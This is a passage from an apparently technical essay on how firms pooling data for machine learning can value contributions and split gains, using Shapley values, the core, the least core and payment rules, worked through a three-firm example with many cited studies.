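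Nerini, Bajardi and Panisson (2024), in *Value is in the Eye of the Beholder*, tested how often such choices change the order of the firms. They used data from Pokec, an online social network, to create 200 artificial groups of four data owners, and ranked the owners in each group by Shapley value. When each owner used its own test set instead of a shared one, the ranking stayed the same in only 16% of groups. It stayed the same in 47.5% when they switched to a different type of model, and in 1.5% when they scored models on statistical parity, which measures whether different groups of people receive positive predictions equally often. These owners were random slices of one network, and some may have been so similar that small changes could reorder them. Rankings might be more stable among real firms of very different sizes.

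Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, propose two ways to choose the test data. A trusted mediator can score everyone on a test set that no firm has seen. If the mediator has no such set, each firm sets aside part of its own data as test cases, and the mediator values each firm's contribution using only the other firms' cases. With the scores above, this rule would give C 56% of the total. However, no two firms are tested on quite the same cases, so two equally useful firms can end up with different values.

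Information gain avoids the dispute because it needs no test cases. It depends only on how much the data narrow down the parameters, whatever predictions the firms later want to make. But the firms have to agree on a model and on how uncertain they were at the start. If the initial variance in the example were 100 instead of 1, C's share would fall from 67% to 49%, because greater initial uncertainty makes the first few observations more informative. Weak firms would therefore argue for a higher initial variance than strong firms would.

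More information doesn't guarantee better predictions. In experiments on diabetes and house prices, Sim and colleagues (2020) found that a firm's model predicted worse after pooling about 15% of the time, even though it contained more information. The information measure also doesn't distinguish new records from copies if the evaluator treats both as independent observations.

In Chen's experiments, the choice of information measure greatly changed the gap between data holders' values. Seven simulated holders each supplied points for estimating a straight line. Chen valued them first by Fisher information, which in this setting grows in direct proportion to the data, and then by information gain, under which extra data are worth less the more the pool already has. The holders ranked in the same order under both measures, but the top holder's Shapley value was about 24 times the second-lowest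 holder's under Fisher information and only 1.7 times under information gain. The comparison uses the second-lowest holder because the lowest held a single useless point. For A, B and C, a measure proportional to data would raise C's share only from 67% to 71%.

### Profit, and the details of the score

A firm's board will probably want to know what the pool earns. In *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, Diehl and Wilson (2025) see promise in valuing models by revenue, because in game theory a coalition's value is what it could really obtain by itself. Measuring profit also accounts for the same improvement being worth more to one firm than to another. If each 0.01 of error cost C five times as much as it cost A or B, for instance because C served five times as many customers, C's share of the gain would rise only from 27% to 30%, because C's error barely falls.

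A firm's share of profit should be labelled as a share of either total earnings or the gain from pooling. At the earlier invented prices, where every firm loses €1,000 for each 0.01 of error, C's Shapley value gives it 47% of the three firms' total earnings but still only 27% of the gain from pooling. These percentages describe the same division, but they differ because the first includes the €260,000 that C would have earned alone.

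Measuring what a coalition can achieve by its profit raises practical problems. Sim and colleagues (2020) point out that a hospital may want a better model but have no revenue to attribute to it, and that members with valuable data may have no money to contribute. Firms would also have to estimate earnings for coalitions that never form, and each firm would have a financial stake in the estimates.

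Even firms that agree on the general approach can disagree on details that look technical. Diehl and Wilson show that two scores can always pick the same best model and still divide the credit differently. Squared error and its square root are an example, since whatever lowers one lowers the other, but they put different weights on improvements to bad and good models. Another is the net benefit of a classifier, such as a diagnostic test:

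$$\text{net benefit} = \text{true positive rate} - \frac{p}{1-p}\times \text{false positive rate}$$

At p = 0.5 the two rates count equally, and at p = 0.6 the false positive rate counts one and a half times as much as the other. Doctors could reasonably disagree about which value in that range to use. Coalitions with too little data to train a sensible model also need a value, so an analyst might use a simpler model for them or enter zero.

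Diehl and Wilson tested all three choices on medical, social and financial data, treating each record as a player. The treatment of small coalitions had large effects, and on a credit dataset it could shift the median record's payout by about five times the average payout. They also give fast procedures that a biased evaluator could use to find the defensible score that most favours a chosen group. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and Heymann, 2025) offers a measure of how far the values in a given dataset would shift if the score changed. A pool could compute this measure before committing to a score.

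There are fewer firms than records, and firms usually differ more from one another, so some details matter less than they do for records. In the example, replacing squared error with its square root moves C's share of the error reduction only from 27% to 29%. But small coalitions matter a great deal in a three-firm pool, because what a firm achieves alone has a third of the weight in its Shapley value. If A's 5 observations were too few to train the agreed model, the rule for that case could affect everyone's share. It would be sensible to agree on such rules before anyone sees the results.

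### The same model can go to everyone

The Shapley value divides a fixed total, v(N), the value of the grand coalition, so a larger share for one firm leaves less for the others. Money has to be divided this way, but a pool can copy a finished model at almost no cost. In Chen's example, two firms' datasets are worth 1 each and 2 together. The Shapley value gives each firm 1, as does the only division in the core. The pool could instead give each firm a copy of the model worth 2, for a total of 4, twice the value of the grand coalition.

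With information gain, ignoring this can make a good pool look bad. The Shapley values in the table are 0.122 each for A and B and 0.507 for C, lower than the 0.203 and 0.626 they have alone. If the pool gave each firm a model worth only its Shapley value, all three would refuse to join, even though a copy of the full model, worth 0.752, would leave them all better off. The Shapley values are lower because information gain has diminishing returns, so the combined data are worth less than the sum of the separate datasets.

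Chen therefore proposes capping the value of each firm's model at v(N) without requiring the firms' rewards to add up to v(N). The Shapley value then measures each firm's relative contribution, and the pool still has to decide how good a model each firm should get.

Total error reduction and total profit avoid this problem because they add up the benefits that all the members get from their own copies or versions of the model. v(N) therefore already includes the effect of copying, and firms can divide that total in money without leaving out any of the gain. They should not treat the value of a single model as the whole gain to be shared.

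### Valuing finished models

So far, valuing a firm's contribution has required its data or something derived from its data during training. Firms that pool only their predictions share neither. In *Model Shapley*, Xu, Lam and colleagues developed a way to value these firms' classifiers from the predictions alone.

The evaluator sends every model the same set of cases with known answers. For each case, a model returns a list of probabilities, such as 80% benign and 20% malignant. The evaluator summarises a model's lists by fitting a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. The fit captures which classes receive the most probability and how consistent the predictions are. The evaluator fits a separate distribution for each true class, because otherwise a model that systematically swapped the classes could look identical to a perfect one.

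To value a group of models, the evaluator adds up the parameters of their distributions, which gives more weight to models with more certain predictions. A group's value is higher the closer this combined distribution is to that of an ideal expert, who puts nearly all the probability on the right answer. A simple formula gives the distance to the expert, so the evaluator can value each group without any new training. The Shapley formula then turns the group values into a value for each model.

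Xu and colleagues tested the method on several standard datasets. Types of model better suited to recognising images received higher values on handwritten digits. With 50 models on offer, a buyer choosing the most valuable ones first needed only 15 for a breast cancer task and 25 for classifying photographs. For markets with many sellers, they trained a model appraiser, a program that predicts a model's Shapley value from its fitted distribution. They trained it on 20% of 150 models, and it predicted the values of the rest with small errors.

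If a pool pays by this method, a firm could raise its payment by making its model more confident without making it more accurate. Xu and colleagues took equally accurate networks and artificially raised the highest probability in some networks' predictions, which increased those networks' values. They regard this as desirable, since a user may prefer a model that is sure of the right answer. But the change added no knowledge, and a firm could make it quickly. The method also needs an agreed set of cases, ideally at least 100 for each class, so firms would again have to settle which test set to use.

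### The cost of training every coalition

For n firms, the exact Shapley value needs 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 coalition values. In the example, formulas give these values. For simple averages, firms can build every coalition's model from the members' own parameters. Neural networks usually need a separate training run for each coalition. If a run takes an hour, three firms need 7 hours of computing and ten firms need 1,023, which is about six weeks on one machine or a day on 43 machines. Fifty firms would need more than 100 billion years on one machine.

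The usual remedy is to average what each firm adds over a random sample of joining orders instead of all of them. With 50 firms, 100 orders take about 5,000 training runs, or roughly two days on 100 machines. Halving the sampling error takes about four times as many orders.

Sampling error is proportionally larger for small firms. If A, B and C estimated their information values from 100 random orders, the standard error would be about 2% of C's value but 5% of A's, because what A adds depends more on which firms have already joined. Lin and colleagues describe ways to get more accurate estimates from the same computing time. The evaluator can pair each order with its reverse, so that a firm that joins early in one joins late in the other. It can also stop partway through an order once the group performs almost as well as the full pool, and assume that the remaining firms add nothing. Stopping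 early saves more computing time when data are plentiful, but it can underestimate the value of a firm that always adds a little.

Another approach is to predict the values of coalitions without training a model for each one. Wang, Yang and Jia (2021), in *Improving Cooperative Game Theory-based Data Valuation via Data Utility Learning*, train models for a sample of coalitions and then fit a small neural network that predicts a coalition's value from the list of its members. They tested this on 15 data points from a collection of flower measurements, few enough to compute exact Shapley values from all 32,768 subsets. With models trained on about 500 subsets, adding predictions for the rest made the estimated Shapley values much more accurate than sampling alone. A linear regression predictor did badly because it missed interactions between points. The players were again single records, and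 firms with large, specialised datasets might interact in ways that are harder to predict.

Computing time is therefore no obstacle for most pools between firms. Sim and colleagues (2026) expect pools to have few members, such as a handful of hospitals, and recommend sampling only for larger groups. A pool of three firms should compute the exact value and use any spare computing time to try other test sets and scores. A pool of ten can do the same unless a single training run takes days. A pool of fifty has to estimate the values by sampling or prediction, and should publish the margin of error with them, since two firms whose estimates differ by less than that margin have no good reason to accept different payments.

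## Dividing the gain in money with the Shapley value

A Shapley value is a share of a total, and most of the total is already inside the firms' improved models, where nobody can hand it over. The firms therefore record what each gains by using its own pooled model and settle the difference in money:

$$\text{payment to firm } i = \phi_i - \text{what firm } i \text{ gains from its own model}$$

If the result is negative, the firm pays. With personalised averaging, the three firms' errors fall by 2.078 in total:

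| | Gain from own model | Shapley value | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.011 | 0.757 | −0.254 |
| B | 1.011 | 0.757 | −0.254 |
| C | 0.055 | 0.563 | +0.508 |

At the hypothetical price used earlier, €1,000 for each 0.01 of error, A and B each pay about €25,400 a year and C receives €50,800. A and B keep three quarters of their gains from the pool, and C's benefit rises from €5,500 to €56,300. The amounts paid and received are equal because the gains and the Shapley values have the same total. When participants can pay each other, a division can always give everyone exactly their Shapley value, a result that *Fair Division by Contribution* (2026) credits to Moulin.

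### When nobody outside the pool pays

The same subtraction fails if the firms measure value by information gain, because the Shapley values divide the value of only one model, 0.752, but every firm holds a copy. All three firms would have to pay, and none would receive money.

Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2022), in *Trade-off between Payoff and Model Rewards in Shapley-Fair Collaborative Machine Learning*, solve this for pools that use their model themselves and don't sell it. With n firms, firm i receives

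$$p_i = n\,\phi_i - v(N)$$

One way to read the formula is that every firm first buys the finished model at its full value, v(N), as if it had brought no data. The firms then divide the resulting pot of n·v(N) in proportion to their Shapley values. In the example, each firm puts in 0.752. A and B each get back 0.367 and C gets back 1.522, so A and B each pay a net 0.385 and C receives a net 0.770. Firms with below-average Shapley values pay, and those with above-average values receive money.

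Nguyen and colleagues prove that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. Two of them, symmetry and linearity, come from the Shapley value. The third, balance, requires the payments to add up to zero, because no outsider puts money in. The fourth replaces the null-player condition and requires a firm that contributes nothing to pay the full v(N), because it still receives a model. The proof adds v(N) back to each payment. This gives a division of n·v(N) that meets all of Shapley's conditions, and only one division does.

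The fourth condition is the most debatable, because it makes a firm without data pay so much for the model that it gains nothing from buying it. Nguyen and colleagues also prove a more general result that allows a lower price. If a non-contributor pays only a fraction of v(N), there is again exactly one rule, and it multiplies every payment by that fraction. The result doesn't determine the fraction, so the firms have to choose it themselves. C ends up with 73% of the total improvement in the three models at full price, 42% at half price and 31% at a third of the price.

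### Who pays whom

The net payments don't separate what A pays for B's data from what it pays for C's. Nguyen and colleagues derive these amounts from a second set of conditions. Each firm's total bill equals the value of its own improvement, v(N) − v({i}). It pays equal amounts to firms that are equally useful to it, and nothing to a firm that adds nothing to what it already has. Together with linearity, these conditions again allow only one solution, in which A pays B the average of what B adds over all the joining orders that start with A.

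| | Pays A | Pays B | Pays C | Total paid | Total received | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.101 | 0.448 | 0.549 | 0.164 | −0.385 |
| B | 0.101 | – | 0.448 | 0.549 | 0.164 | −0.385 |
| C | 0.063 | 0.063 | – | 0.126 | 0.896 | +0.770 |

The net payments match those of the first formula. The table also shows that each firm pays out the full value of its own improvement and is left with what the others pay for its data. If only B and C pooled, B would gain 0.490 from C's data and C would gain 0.067 from B's. The payments would swap these gains, leaving B 0.067 better off and C 0.490 better off.

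As long as extra data never lower a coalition's value, no firm can lose when the gain is divided by the Shapley value, because no firm's data are given a negative price. But a weak firm may gain very little.

### 73% or 41%

The firms could instead apply the Shapley value to the improvement itself. A coalition's value is then the total improvement in its members' models, as in the error-reduction case, but measured in information. This lowers C's share to 41%.

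An older proposal, *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek, 2019), falls in between. Each firm pays a fee in advance that would cover a perfect model, and all firms pay the same price per unit of accuracy. The pool refunds the part of the fee that the real model doesn't earn and divides the rest by Shapley value. The calculation counts the value of one model plus the improvements of all the members, so a firm gets some credit for what it knew before it joined.

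| Rule | A and B each pay | C receives | C's share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Shapley value of the improvement | 0.186 | 0.372 | 41% |
| Ohrimenko and colleagues | 0.249 | 0.497 | 51% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 0.385 | 0.770 | 73% |

All four rows describe the same firms, data and models. The gap between 41% and 73% comes from a single assumption about firms that haven't joined yet. A later payment scheme, from *You Get What You Give* (Murhekar, Song and colleagues, 2025), helps to show this. It makes each firm's benefit equal to its Shapley share. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026) gives the value function behind the payments, in which a coalition is worth what its data would do for all the firms, members or not. If every firm gets the same value from the same model, a coalition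 S is worth n·v(S), and the payments are again n·φ<sub>i</sub> − v(N).

The 73% rule credits C for what its data could do for A, even in the orders where A joins after C. The 41% rule counts that benefit only once A joins, so A gets part of the credit. For example, a firm with no data that pooled with C alone would pay C the full 0.626 under the 73% rule and half of that under the 41% rule.

*A Mechanism for Mutual Fairness in Cooperative Games with Replicable Resources* (Filter, Möller and Özçep, 2025) proposes another test for goods that can be copied. Under this test, called balanced reciprocity, any two members gain equally from each other's participation. The paper's mechanism rewards members with models, but the standard makes sense for money too. Under the 41% rule, A and C each gain 0.219 from the other's presence. Under the 73% rule, C gains 0.405 from A's presence, while A gains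 0.020 from C's.

That is a poor return for A, which would be nearly as well off pooling with B alone. The 73% rule suits a strong firm that could sell its model to many others at full value. If only A and B have a use for C's data, C needs them as much as they need C, and the 41% rule seems more reasonable.

### Firms that can't afford the payment

A small clinic may be unable to find the money, however fair the price. Under the scheme of Ohrimenko and colleagues, such a firm can't take part, even if its data would help everybody else. Nguyen and colleagues let it buy a worse model instead. Firm i gets a fraction λ<sub>i</sub> of the possible improvement, so that its model is worth

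$$v(\{i\}) + \lambda_i\,\big[v(N) - v(\{i\})\big]$$

and its payments to all the other firms shrink by the same fraction. Writing p<sub>ij</sub> for what i would pay j at full price, and b<sub>i</sub> for i's budget, the fractions have to satisfy

$$\lambda_i \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij} - \sum_{j \neq i} \lambda_j\, p_{ji} \ \le\ b_i$$

for every firm. A standard optimisation, a linear programme, finds the largest fractions that do. To build the worse model, the pool starts from the firm's own model, continues training it on the pooled data, and stops when it reaches the right accuracy.

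If none of the three firms has any money, A and B get 14% of their possible improvement. Their models are then as good as if each had 7.5 observations, compared with 35 in the full pool. They can offer C only their data, which are of little use to C. If each could pay half of the 0.385, they would get 57% of the improvement, and their models would be as good as if each had about 18 observations.

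One firm's money also helps the others. Suppose A can pay whatever is needed and B starts with no money. A's payment for B's data gives B something to spend, which raises B's share of its possible improvement from 14% to 30%. A's net payment also rises, from 0.385 to 0.456, because B buys less from A than it would if it could pay the full price. With a budget of exactly 0.385, A would get 87% of its possible improvement, which contradicts the paper's claim that a firm able to cover its original net payment always gets the full model.

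Nguyen and colleagues tested the scheme on the MNIST digits with five simulated firms. One held only zeros, and the others held the digits 1–2, 0–3, 3–5 and 6–9. Without budget limits, all five received the best model, and the firm with 6–9 received the most money because no other firm had those digits. The firm with 0–3 already had zeros, so it paid nothing for the first firm's zeros.

With all budgets set to zero, every firm still got a better model than its own, but the improvements were unequal, at about 58 percentage points of accuracy for the firm with the digits 6–9 and 9 points for the firm with only zeros. Going from no accuracy to perfect accuracy cost 1, and giving the zeros-only firm a budget of 0.3 raised its improvement to 40 points. Three of the other firms gained a further 6 to 13 points each, because they could spend what it paid them. The firm with 6–9 already had the best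 model and took its benefit in cash.

These firms held different digits, so almost every firm was useful to some other firm. Firms without money fare worse in a pool like that of A, B and C, where the weak firms have only a little more of what the others already hold.

### Does a firm deserve what it adds?

C receives the same payment whether its data come from effort or from luck, which is the difference between Donahue and Kleinberg's two hospitals. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) argues that fairness must account for structural asymmetries between participants, which are built into how real pools operate. If C's advantage is luck, it is hard to see why A, which was less lucky, should also have to pay.

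I think most economists would say the best reply is that the payment buys C's participation and is not a reward. Without it, C has little reason to join. A health ministry that thinks the starting positions are unjust can subsidise A's and B's payments, and C will still have a reason to join.

The rule also rewards future effort, but too much. If A collected a sixth observation under the 73% rule, the three models together would be worth 0.033 more, but A would be 0.062 better off, at the expense of B and C. This happens because the Shapley value averages over small coalitions, in which an extra observation is worth more than it is in the full pool. Alkarmi and colleagues prove for a similar model that when firms choose how much data to collect, at least one collects more than the amount that would maximise the total benefit.

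They also point out that the Shapley payments ignore what the data cost. When firms' data differ in usefulness, a firm can end up worse off than it would be alone, even if every firm's data help every other firm. Their alternative reimburses each firm's costs and charges it for the data it uses, with each unit priced at the value of the last one. This maximises the total benefit and leaves no firm worse off than it would be alone, provided that no firm's data harm another's model. However, it ties payments less closely to contributions. In one simulation with three unequal firms, one firm received 1.39 times its Shapley share and another received 0.80 times its share.

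Procaccia and colleagues go further and would pay each firm exactly what its samples cost. That comes closer to paying for effort, but it would give C nothing for records it already has at no extra cost.

Another objection is that Nguyen and colleagues convert information or accuracy into money at a single price per unit for all the firms. A better model may be worth much less to a village clinic than to a hospital chain. Firm A pays 0.385 for an improvement of 0.549, so it loses by joining if it values a unit of information at less than 70% of the common price.

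The pool can fix this by charging A at A's own rate, because the table of who pays whom shows that each firm's bill depends only on its own improvement. If information is worth half as much to A, its bill falls from 0.549 to 0.275. It still receives 0.164 from the others, so it is better off by 0.164. The drawback is that A now has an incentive to understate how much a good model is worth to it.

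*Incentivizing Black-Box Model Sharing with Fair Rewards and Payoffs* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives an exchange rate between money and predictions from each firm's contribution. The firms share only predictions, and a firm's contribution is its average weight in the combined prediction. A firm can pay for additional predictions to train on, and the more it has contributed, the more predictions each unit of money buys. A firm with a seventh of the weight gets 1.17 units of predictions per unit of money, and one with half the weight gets 2. The money goes to the other firms in proportion to their weights. This rewards contributors, but the firms still have to agree on what one unit of predictions is worth in euros.

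Payments may also price out poor firms. Budget limits let these firms join but give them a worse model, which is a poor solution for A and B. Letting them pay later may be better. The improvement is worth more to A than the payment, so if A earns money from its predictions, it could pay C a royalty out of the extra revenue. That doesn't help a public hospital whose better diagnoses bring in no money.

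### Bargaining over a model before it exists

In the cases so far, the firms already had their data, and the way they divided the gain didn't change it. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2024) studies a generalist that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it to one field, such as medicine or law. The two firms agree how to split the revenue before each decides how much to invest. Giving one firm a larger share leads it to invest more and the other to invest less.

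Suppose that each firm's cost rises with the square of the improvement it makes, and that the same improvement costs the specialist half as much as the generalist. From the formulas in the paper, the generalist's share of the revenue would be:

| What the agreement aims for | Generalist's share |
|---|---|
| The best possible model | 0% |
| Equal fractions of the most each could hope for | 30% |
| The highest joint profit | 33% |
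| The highest product of the two profits (Nash) | 38% |
| Equal profits | 42% |
| Whatever suits the generalist best | 67% |

Even a generalist that could set the terms would leave the specialist a third, because a specialist with no share would do no work. Laufer and colleagues describe division by contribution as one of many possible agreements, each with its own moral assumptions.

If the generalist and the specialist can earn nothing without each other, the Shapley value splits their profit equally. If they can only set a revenue share, equalizing their profits lowers their joint profit by about 1%. They could avoid this loss by setting the generalist's share at 33%, so that both invest the right amounts, and adding a fixed payment from the specialist. If C and its partners still had data to collect, they would also benefit from using one set of terms to get the right amount of work done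 and a lump sum to make the result fair.

When there are several specialists, some may resell the general model without improving it. Laufer and colleagues call them free-riders, though these firms still pay the generalist its share. A specialist free-rides when the model is already profitable in its field and further work would cost more than it would bring in. Similarly, a weak firm that uses C's model unchanged may still be a good customer.

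### When outsiders pay

If a company outside the pool buys the model, the ordinary Shapley value is enough to divide the money, and C gets 67%. *The Cost of Balanced Training-Data Production in an Online Data Market* (2025) describes a similar marketplace, where buyers bid for accurate predictions about particular groups of people. A buyer whose bid reaches the reserve price gets predictions from a model trained on all the sellers' data, and the marketplace divides the revenue by Shapley value.

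The result can be less fair if the marketplace doesn't use all the data. *Fair Revenue Distribution in Data Markets* (Joseph, Song and Ray Chaudhury, 2026) considers several sellers with interchangeable datasets. One dataset may be enough to earn the maximum revenue, so the marketplace uses that one and the other sellers get nothing. This could happen to A or B if a buyer needed only one of them alongside C.

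Joseph and colleagues propose guaranteeing each seller a minimum payment and letting the marketplace earn as much as it can within that constraint. They prove that finding the best arrangement is computationally intractable in general, even with one type of buyer and the same minimum for every seller. If additional datasets bring diminishing returns, a fast method can approximate both the revenue and the minimum payments to within a factor that grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of sellers. The difficulty hardly matters for three firms, because they can check all seven combinations of their data. But they have to agree on the minimum before the first buyer arrives, while A and B still don't know which of them the buyer will choose.

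## Checking that no group of firms would do better by leaving

A division can be fair by Shapley's conditions and still fail because two of the firms would rather pool without the third. To find out, the firms compare what each possible group would receive with what it could achieve by itself. With personalised averaging, and value measured as the total fall in errors, a division (x<sub>A</sub>, x<sub>B</sub>, x<sub>C</sub>) of the 2.078 is in the core if

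$$x_A \ge 0, \quad x_B \ge 0, \quad x_C \ge 0$$

$$x_A + x_B \ge 1.333, \quad x_A + x_C \ge 0.945, \quad x_B + x_C \ge 0.945$$

The Shapley division gives A and B 0.757 each and C 0.563. A and B together receive 1.515, which is 0.181 more than they could achieve as a pair. C and either weak firm together receive 1.321, well above the 0.945 they could achieve on their own. The division therefore passes the check. This was not guaranteed in advance because the game is not convex, since B adds 1.333 to A alone but only 1.133 to A and C together.

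### How much C can ask for

A and B must receive at least 1.333 between them, so C can receive at most 2.078 − 1.333 = 0.745. Its lower limit is zero. At the invented price of €1,000 for each 0.01 of error, the core contains all of these divisions:

| Division | A and B each | C | Payment to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible for C | 1.039 | 0 | −€5,500 |
| No payments | 1.011 | 0.055 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.757 | 0.563 | €50,800 |
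| Highest possible for C | 0.667 | 0.745 | €69,000 |

A pool without payments is therefore just as stable as one that pays C €50,800 a year. Any pool with personalised averaging is also stable without payments, because no firm would get a better model in a smaller pool.

The most C can demand depends on what the others could do without it. If C could pool only with B, it could demand up to the whole 0.945, because B would have no other partner. With A in the market as well, C's limit drops to 0.745. If a second strong firm with 25 observations joined them, the limit would drop to 0.315, because A and B could get most of the same help from C's rival. A strong firm has bargaining power because it is hard to replace, and holding more data helps it only by making it harder to replace.

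Divisions in the core can still be very unfair. One gives A 1.133, B 0.200 and C 0.745, even though A and B hold the same amount of data. B can't gain by leaving with C, because C already receives so much that their combined share equals the 0.945 they could achieve as a pair. The firms can use the core to rule out divisions that won't last, but they need another standard, such as the Shapley value, to choose among the rest.

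### When no division is stable

In the earlier example with invented prices, the core is empty under uniform averaging because all three firms together reduce their errors by only 0.890, while A and B as a pair reduce them by 1.0.

The core is the set of divisions that no group of firms would do better by leaving. It is also empty if the firms divide information gain as a single sum, because the values of their separate datasets add up to 1.03, while the combined data are worth only 0.752.

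The third firm makes the total worse in the uniform pool, but in the information game the problem comes only from how a coalition's value is counted, and it disappears if that value includes a copy of the model for each member. The three copies are worth 2.256. If no firm pays another, each has 0.752, and no smaller group can build a model worth that much, so this division is in the core. The three payment rules that gave C 41%, 51% and 73% of the total improvement also produce divisions in the core. C's share can be as high as 77% in the core, so even the rule that favours C most would not give A and B a reason to leave.

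Pools that share risk instead of models don't have this difficulty. In *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools*, Blier-Wong and Lauzier (2026) study insurers, governments and other institutions that pool uncertain losses and can pay each other. They prove that the core is never empty if all members are risk averse. A risk pool can always leave some members with their original losses, while firms that share a single averaged model must all use the same parameters.

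### The smallest shortfall

If the core is empty but the firms still want to stay together, they can look for the division that comes closest to it. The least core allows every coalition to fall short of its own value by the same amount e, and makes e as small as possible:

$$\min_{x,\,e}\ e \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in N} x_i = v(N), \qquad \sum_{i \in S} x_i \ge v(S) - e \ \text{ for every smaller coalition } S$$

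This is a linear programme, which standard software can solve quickly for a few firms. The uniform pool can be solved by hand. A and B together must receive at least 1 − e, and C at least −e. The three firms receive 0.890 in total, so 0.890 ≥ 1 − 2e, and e is at least 0.055. At that value A and B share 0.945, and C is 0.055 worse off than it would be alone.

C's own error rises by only 0.008 in this pool, so C would have to pay A and B another 0.047 to bring its loss up to 0.055. No sensible firm would agree to pay for a worse model. Leaving C out is better, as it was in the pool without payments, and raises the total from 0.890 to 1.0. The linear programme doesn't include this option because it is set up with every firm staying in the pool.

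Sometimes every member has to stay. *Toward a Sustainable Federated Learning Ecosystem* (Ni, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of public safety networks, where losing one operator could endanger the shared purpose. A government that insisted on the three-way uniform pool could make it stable by adding 0.110, or about €11,000 a year, which would raise the total to 1.0.

Ni and colleagues also apply the least core to a simulated pool of three health providers, where the accounting problem arises. One provider holds patients' age and sex, another general clinical measurements, and a third cardiology results. The value of a coalition is its model's recall, the share of patients with heart disease that it detects. In a representative run, recall was 0.50, 0.61 and 0.82 for the providers alone and 0.86 for all three together. The least core divides the 0.86 into 0.14, 0.25 and 0.46, each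 0.36 less than the provider's recall alone. Ni and colleagues point out that the cardiology unit gets more than the 0.43 the Shapley value would give it, which seems right for the provider with the most relevant data. But if 0.46 were its actual return, it would do much better alone. Sharing the pooled predictions would instead improve detection for all three.

When the core is not empty, the same programme finds a negative e, and every group receives at least the size of e more than it could achieve by leaving. In the personalised pool, the best division gives A and B 0.822 each and C 0.434, so every pair receives 0.311 more than it could achieve by leaving. C receives a payment of €37,900, less than the €50,800 under the Shapley value.

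That division could leave an existing member worse off when the pool grows. If B and C pooled first and divided their gain by the same rule, each would get 0.473. C's benefit would fall to 0.434 when A joined, so C would have reason to keep A out. Under the Shapley value, C's benefit would rise from 0.473 to 0.563. Blier-Wong and Lauzier call a rule entry-monotone if existing members never lose when a newcomer joins. They show that neither the Shapley value nor refinements of the least core have this property in general, so a pool that expects to grow should test its rule on likely newcomers too.

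### Core or Shapley value

Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*, argue that research on data valuation has relied too heavily on the Shapley value. They say that if the aim is to set payments, every group of suppliers should get at least what its data are worth, or the group will leave. They also cite behavioural research in which the core predicted how people divide money in markets, while the Shapley value had weaker support.

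The least core usually contains many divisions. Yan and Procaccia pick the one with the smallest sum of squared payments, and note that it meets all of Shapley's conditions except linearity. They don't think linearity matters much here, since one can score models on a whole test set at once instead of adding up the results of a separate game for each test case. Linearity matters more to firms that pool their work on several tasks, because without it, dividing the gains task by task could give a different result from dividing the total.

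In the personalised pool, stability doesn't favour either method, because the Shapley division is already in the core. The case for the least core is stronger in the uniform pool, where C adds 0.289 when it joins either weak firm alone but subtracts 0.110 when it joins both. The Shapley value averages these effects and rewards C with 0.060, even though the full pool would do better without it. The least core gives C −0.055.

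Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, study this pattern in image recognition. They call a feature a contextual distractor if adding it to the rest of the image lowers the score for the correct class. In one test, they put a red marker on every training picture of a dog and on some pictures of cats, so the marker suggested "dog" even in a picture of a cat. They prove that if a feature's average contribution falls as more of the image becomes visible, the Shapley value can credit it with more than any least-core division does. The Shapley value gives equal weight to every group size, including small groups in which the feature may help. The least core has to give the rest of the image almost all of the score it could achieve without the distractor.

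The choice among least-core divisions also matters. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026) gives an example in which four useful players contribute 6, 8, 12 and 14, and earn a bonus of 60 if all four are present. Each of two distractors adds 5 to any group it joins but cancels the bonus. The Shapley value gives each distractor 3, while the least-core division with the smallest sum of squared payments gives each −10. But that division also gives each useful player 17.5, although one contributes more than twice as much as another. The nucleolus, which minimises the largest shortfall, then the next largest and so on, also gives each distractor −10, but it pays the useful players between 13.5 and 21.5, in order of contribution. Firms that chose the least core would probably prefer the nucleolus.

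Some software requires every payment to be at least zero, which makes it impossible to charge a harmful member. In the uniform pool, this requirement would double the smallest shortfall from 0.055 to 0.110, and A and B would bear all of it.

### What the experiments compare

Most experiments that compare the two methods rank training records by value, remove the highest-ranked ones a few percent at a time, and retrain the model. A faster drop in accuracy indicates a better ranking. Removing the lowest-ranked records should reduce accuracy only slightly, or even improve it.

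Yan and Procaccia gave the least core and the Shapley value the same limited number of coalitions to evaluate, between 5,000 and 50,000. The least core did clearly better on 200 artificial records and slightly better on 600 photographs of dogs and fish. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you’ll love the core*, repeated the work. They confirmed that the least core was better at finding the most valuable records, but on the photographs the difference was only about half a percentage point of accuracy. The least core was similar or worse at finding bad records. When they deliberately mislabelled some emails, the Shapley value detected about 50% more of the mislabelled emails than the least core did.

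Later results also depend on the task. Gemp, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling*, found that the least core was better than the Shapley value at picking out the most important records in data on house prices and diabetes, but worse on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on which of two language models gave the better answer. Kera and colleagues reran the original removal tests with a smoothed version of the least core that approximates the nucleolus. When they removed the best artificial records, accuracy averaged 3 to 5 percentage points lower than with the Shapley ranking, so the least core had found more important records. The differences were below one point on the photographs and when they removed the worst records.

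These tests are weak evidence about payments between firms, because a ranking can be excellent even if the amounts would make half the suppliers leave. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado doubt that such values are suitable for payments, because most records get values close to zero and their order can change when the training is repeated. Firms should therefore train each coalition's model several times. For example, if the estimate for A and B as a pair were too low by more than 0.181, the Shapley division would not actually be in the core.

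### Pools too large to check completely

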